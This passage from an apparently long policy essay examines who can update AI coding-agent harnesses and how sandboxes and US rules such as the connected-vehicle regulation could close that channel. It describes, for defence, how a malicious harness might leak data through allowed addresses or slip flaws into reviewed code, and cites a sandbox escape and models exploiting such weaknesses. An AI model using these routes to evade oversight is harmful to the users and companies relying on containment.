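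A fork's owner also has to copy each security fix from the original, which gets harder as the two versions diverge. If the owner shares the fork, its other users depend on a new maintainer with their own update channel. Compiling the harness yourself also doesn't change its additions, so a home-built copy of Qwen Code will still pass on whatever a remote tool server sends.

### A sandbox with a list of permitted addresses

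The strongest defence is for the company to run the harness inside a sandbox, such as a separate virtual machine, and send all its traffic through a filter that allows only listed addresses. This works whether or not the harness follows its settings. If the download servers aren't on the list, updates can't arrive. The harness also can't send information to an unlisted address.

*running claude code in a network sandbox* describes such a setup, in which Claude Code reaches its model only through the company's own gateway. The setup also turns off automatic updates, because otherwise the program tries to update itself at every start and fails.

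To close the channel, the list of permitted addresses has to apply to the harness itself, not only to the code the agent runs. In November 2026 Willison released sandboxes for that code, with a list of permitted addresses and a way to use passwords without showing them to the agent. This is a good way to contain a model's mistakes or a malicious package, but it doesn't restrict the harness or its vendor, because the agent itself runs outside the sandbox. The same is true of some built-in sandboxes. Anthropic states that in Claude Desktop, Claude Code sends its telemetry from outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent's address list doesn't affect it.

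Filtering by address can also be too coarse. Claude Code sends model requests to api.anthropic.com, as Anthropic lists in its network requirements, and sends usage telemetry to the same address, so a filter that checks only the address has to allow both or block both. Kiro, an Amazon coding tool, uses separate addresses for telemetry and updates, so a customer can block them and keep the model. Other vendors could easily do the same.

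Any permitted address can carry traffic the company didn't intend. If the list includes a site for sharing code, a malicious harness could upload files there. The harness also edits the company's own code, and those edits leave the sandbox when a programmer accepts them. A malicious harness could therefore add a flaw to the finished product without using the network, so somebody still has to review the changes.

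Sandboxes can fail too. Rashidi mentions a flaw in runc, a program that many sandboxes rely on, that let software escape onto the host machine. Rashidi also mentions a benchmark on which leading models found and used such weaknesses. Buyers have little help in choosing between designs. None of the papers in Rashidi's survey that propose ways to isolate agents tests its design against the access-control systems that others have proposed.

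If the model is hosted, the list must include its address, so the model's operator can still read the prompts and influence what the agent does, however strict the rest of the list is. If the company runs frozen weights on its own server, the list can be a single internal address. OpenCode, for instance, can work without an internet connection once the user turns off its updates and remote configuration and connects it to a local model.

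All six routes are then closed, and the harness is in much the same position as the weights. Its vendor could have hidden something in it before the company installed it, but can't change it or receive data from it afterwards. The harness will keep working, with the flaws it had when it was installed. When the company eventually wants a newer version, it will have to install one and decide again whether to trust whoever made it.

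## How rules separate maintained software from a finished copy

Few users will seal their coding tool inside a sandbox, so it matters whether a government or an employer can set rules about update channels for them. Most rules about foreign technology are based on who made a product, while a rule about update channels would be based on who can still change it. One American regulation, written for cars, uses both criteria to some extent.

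### The connected-vehicle rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had banned Kaspersky's products the year before, restricted Chinese and Russian technology in cars and other light vehicles. The rule covers software that connects a car to outside networks and software that drives it without a human. Carmakers may not knowingly import or sell cars with such software if a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. The bureau feared that cars would send out data and that someone abroad could manipulate them remotely.

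So far, the test is who made or supplied the software. But the definitions in the eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online edition of the rule, contain two exemptions that matter for agent software.

One exemption in the rule covers software components that date from before March 17, 2026, provided that no entity under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction has "maintained, augmented, or otherwise altered" them since. A carmaker can therefore keep old Chinese code if Chinese companies stop working on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) explains that tracing everyone who had contributed to a mature body of code would be a heavy burden, and that the delay gave companies time to bring the rights and the maintenance in-house. The bureau wanted to address the risk from software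 "actively maintained in the PRC and Russia".

Venable's *BIS Connected Vehicle Rule Requires Vehicle Software to be Disconnected from China* (2026) advises carmakers to keep documents showing that control of the code actually changed hands. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, software that a foreign person supplies after the cut-off date is not exempt, even if it was written earlier.

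The other exemption is for open-source software, whose human-readable source code is available "in its entirety" for users to study, change and pass on. The exemption lapses if someone modifies the software for proprietary purposes and doesn't share the result. Commenters asked about open-source code that Chinese or Russian entities had modified. The bureau declined to limit the exemption based on where a project's administrators or contributors are located, and said it relied on the transparency of open source to expose compromised code.

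Outside these exemptions, one Chinese component makes a whole self-driving suite count as Chinese. The bureau refused to set a minimum percentage because a company could get below it by adding more code.

### Three cases

The rule doesn't apply to coding tools, but its tests are clear enough to try on them, with the same cut-off date. The third case has two rows because the result depends on whether the American maintainer publishes its code.

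| Case | Open-source exemption | Older-software exemption | Can the Chinese developer change the installed copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese weights in an American harness | Probably not | Only if supplied before the cut-off | No |
| Chinese open-source harness that updates itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| American fork of that harness, code published | Yes | Not needed | No |
| American fork of that harness, code kept private | No | Only if no later Chinese code goes in | No |

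When an American harness runs Chinese weights, the harness itself is not a problem, but it isn't clear whether the weights would count as software. If they did, the open-source exemption probably wouldn't cover them, because a weight file is not human-readable source code. The bureau added the words "in its entirety" because of how AI developers had come to use the term "open-source".

The remaining difference is the date. A company that downloaded DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 could keep using it. A company that downloaded Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, would be in breach, although Moonshot has no more access to that copy than DeepSeek has to the other. Under the bureau's guidance on late supply, a company that got DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek today would probably be in breach too, even though its file would be identical to the one lawfully downloaded in 2025.

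The rule would exempt Qwen Code, Alibaba's self-updating harness, because its source is public, even though this is the only one of the cases in which a Chinese company can change software on an American's machine. Relying on transparency makes some sense for a car, since the manufacturer can inspect a component before it ships, but much less for a program that installs each release before most users could have read it. Zhipu's ZCode would fail both tests as a closed program, but Zhipu has promised to publish the code. If it did, ZCode could qualify for the exemption while Zhipu kept sending updates.

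An American fork of Qwen Code would be exempt as long as its maintainer published the code. A bank that made its own fork, removed the updater and telemetry, and kept the result private would lose the open-source exemption and have to rely on the one for older software. It could start from code published before the cut-off and have its own staff maintain it. Employees' Chinese citizenship wouldn't by itself be a problem under the rule. But any security fix copied from Alibaba's later versions, however small, would be new Chinese code, so the bank would have to write its own fixes or publish its fork.

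For agent software, the car rule gets the risks nearly backwards. It would allow the self-updating harness but create obstacles for the private fork and the newer weights, because its main test is still who made or supplied the software, and maintenance appears only in an exemption.

A rule aimed at the channel would mainly test whether anyone under a rival state's jurisdiction can send code or settings to installed copies. Frozen weights of any date would pass, as would both forks if their maintainers reviewed what they copied. Qwen Code would fail until its user switched off the updater or took releases from an American mirror. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce against copies already in use, because a government can forbid further updates but, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, can't recall downloaded weights.

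It still wouldn't stop thieves. In its reasons for the car rule, the bureau cites SolarWinds, an American company. Russian intelligence used a SolarWinds software update to deliver malware, in an attack that affected more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies.

### Commerce's powers over agent software

The Commerce Department probably has the authority to write such a rule under Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019. The order covers information technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by people under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. Commerce can act if a transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage to the technology, including its "installation, operation, or maintenance". A harness that a Chinese company updates seems to fit that wording well. The order covers acquisition and use as well as sale, so it probably applies even if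 the software is free.

The car rule's definition also includes companies anywhere in the world that a China-based company has the power to direct, so a foreign subsidiary would offer little protection. If Commerce used the same definition for agents, Moonshot's Singapore company would very likely be covered.

Just Security describes two ways to use these powers on Chinese AI. Commerce could name particular developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a category of technology, as it did with cars. The article focuses on models, and suggests barring American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese developers' services. It lists agent harnesses among the main targets for new testing standards, but it treats them as products that might contain a Chinese model and doesn't discuss who updates them.

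The law behind the executive order limits what Commerce could do, because it doesn't allow the president to restrict "information or informational materials". The bureau reads this as protecting expressive works such as films and publications, and defends the car rule by saying that it regulates what software can do. It would be easy to defend a rule on programs that run shell commands in the same way, but it might be harder to defend one on skills that consist mostly of written instructions, or on files of weights. The bureau also left cloud infrastructure out of the car rule. If a rule for agents did the same, it could miss remote tool servers and hosted models.

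There was no public sign by early December 2026 that Commerce had used these powers against any agent software. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that after a trade truce with China in October 2025, the department's leaders told the office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) lists restrictions on Chinese hardware for American data centres among the measures the administration shelved.

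The government's other moves on Chinese AI would not have applied to agent software anyway. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List but the administration had held off. That list restricts what Americans may export to a company, so a listing would not stop them from installing its software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a November rule on foreign access to American chips through data centres abroad, which also concerns exports. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

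### Proposals aimed at agents

The IAPS memo on Kimi Claw makes four recommendations to the federal government:

- CAISI and the Commerce Department, working with the intelligence agencies, should urgently assess Kimi Claw's data flows, infrastructure and security.
- Agencies should publish a warning about giving always-on agents access to personal and company data, with specific reference to services hosted by companies subject to Chinese law.
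- The government should support American-hosted agents that can compete on price.
- It should consider banning OpenClaw, along with AI services from Moonshot and the rest of the Chinese AI industry, from federal devices and from contractors' devices used for federal work.

None of these recommendations separates maintained tools from weights. The proposed ban covers AI "services", so an agency that ran Kimi's weights on its own server with an American harness would arguably fall outside it, but the memo doesn't address this case. The ban would cover every deployment of OpenClaw, whichever model it used and whoever maintained that copy. That may be sensible given OpenClaw's security record, but it bans a product without addressing channels for ongoing access. The first recommendation is the most promising, because an assessment of "Bring Your Own Claw" would almost have to cover what Moonshot's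 plugin can do on a user's computer and who can change it.

The November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Two of the report's 12 proposals closely match that heading. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The report also recommends barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with what Bot Mutiny calls a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

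Both summaries describe these as rules about models, and neither mentions a separate test for the tools that run them. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) likewise describes an investigation focused on the models' origin, data and training, and on how companies acquire them. A ban that covered only Chinese models would allow a contractor to use ZCode with an American model, even though this would put a Chinese company's self-updating program on its machines. The same ban would prohibit another contractor from running Qwen's weights on a server with no outside connection.

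The car rule requires manufacturers to record the author, time, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to covered software. A bill of materials for agents could close the gap if it added further entries, the most useful being who can change each component after installation, and by which route. For a typical harness, that entry would list the vendor, the maintainers of several plugins and perhaps the operator of a remote tool server, while for a file of weights it would be empty.

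The record would also have to stay current as the software changes. Under the car rule, an update alone doesn't require a new declaration to the government, and a tool that changes as often as Claude Code would need the same exemption. Requiring a new record whenever the maintainer changes would be more practical. Commerce has already done something similar for cars. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations* (2026) describes an authorisation that clears software only if it and its supplier are listed together in an approved registry. A similar registry for agents could have required a new entry for Cursor when SpaceX bought it.

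Employers can adopt such a test without waiting for a law. Some already restrict particular tools, as Alibaba did with Claude Code. Meta and other large technology companies restrict OpenClaw on work devices, according to a WIRED report cited by IAPS. A more precise policy would let staff use any harness whose updates come only from the company's own mirror. Government guidance could help spread such policies. According to Just Security, an American standard for protecting sensitive information began as voluntary guidance and became a condition of defence contracts.

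### If every state copied the rule

Any country can write a similar rule against American software. If China adopted the car rule's definitions but replaced "foreign adversary" with "the United States", Claude Code would fail the test, and so would any other closed American tool. China's warning about Claude Code shows that its government already thinks about American tools this way. If every country adopted such a rule, programmers would have to choose their tools by nationality, and countries with no AI industry of their own would have to side with a country that has one.

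The United States has also given foreign officials a real example to cite when they argue that American AI companies answer to the US government. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models because of an order that required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a worldwide requirement of this kind as unprecedented, and notes that a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it.

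In reply, Just Security proposes testing every product the same way. A model that met published standards would count as safe whether it was American or foreign, and joint assessments with allies would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. This works better for models than for agent software. A test of frozen weights stays valid as long as the file is unchanged, whereas a test of a harness covers only one version, which the vendor may replace the next day.

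An equivalent rule for a harness would test the channel through which the vendor can change it. A government could require all agent software on its machines, from any country, to keep working with updates and remote settings blocked, and to take new versions only from a mirror the government controls. If every state copied that requirement, vendors would have to build tools that customers can disconnect, which would be good for most users.

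A rule based on the nationality of a program's maintainer would also do less damage if other countries copied it than a rule based on its author's nationality. If China adopted the maintainer rule, companies in Shanghai could still use a Chinese firm's fork of OpenAI's open-source Codex. They couldn't use a fork of Claude Code, because its code is closed, so the rule would give vendors a commercial reason to open their code.

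Neither answer fully removes the objection. Defence ministries will keep refusing tools from rival states even when the tools pass every test, because a mirror can't screen out a flaw its reviewers miss. That is a reason to apply strict nationality rules in a few sensitive places, but it doesn't justify applying them to every company that writes software.
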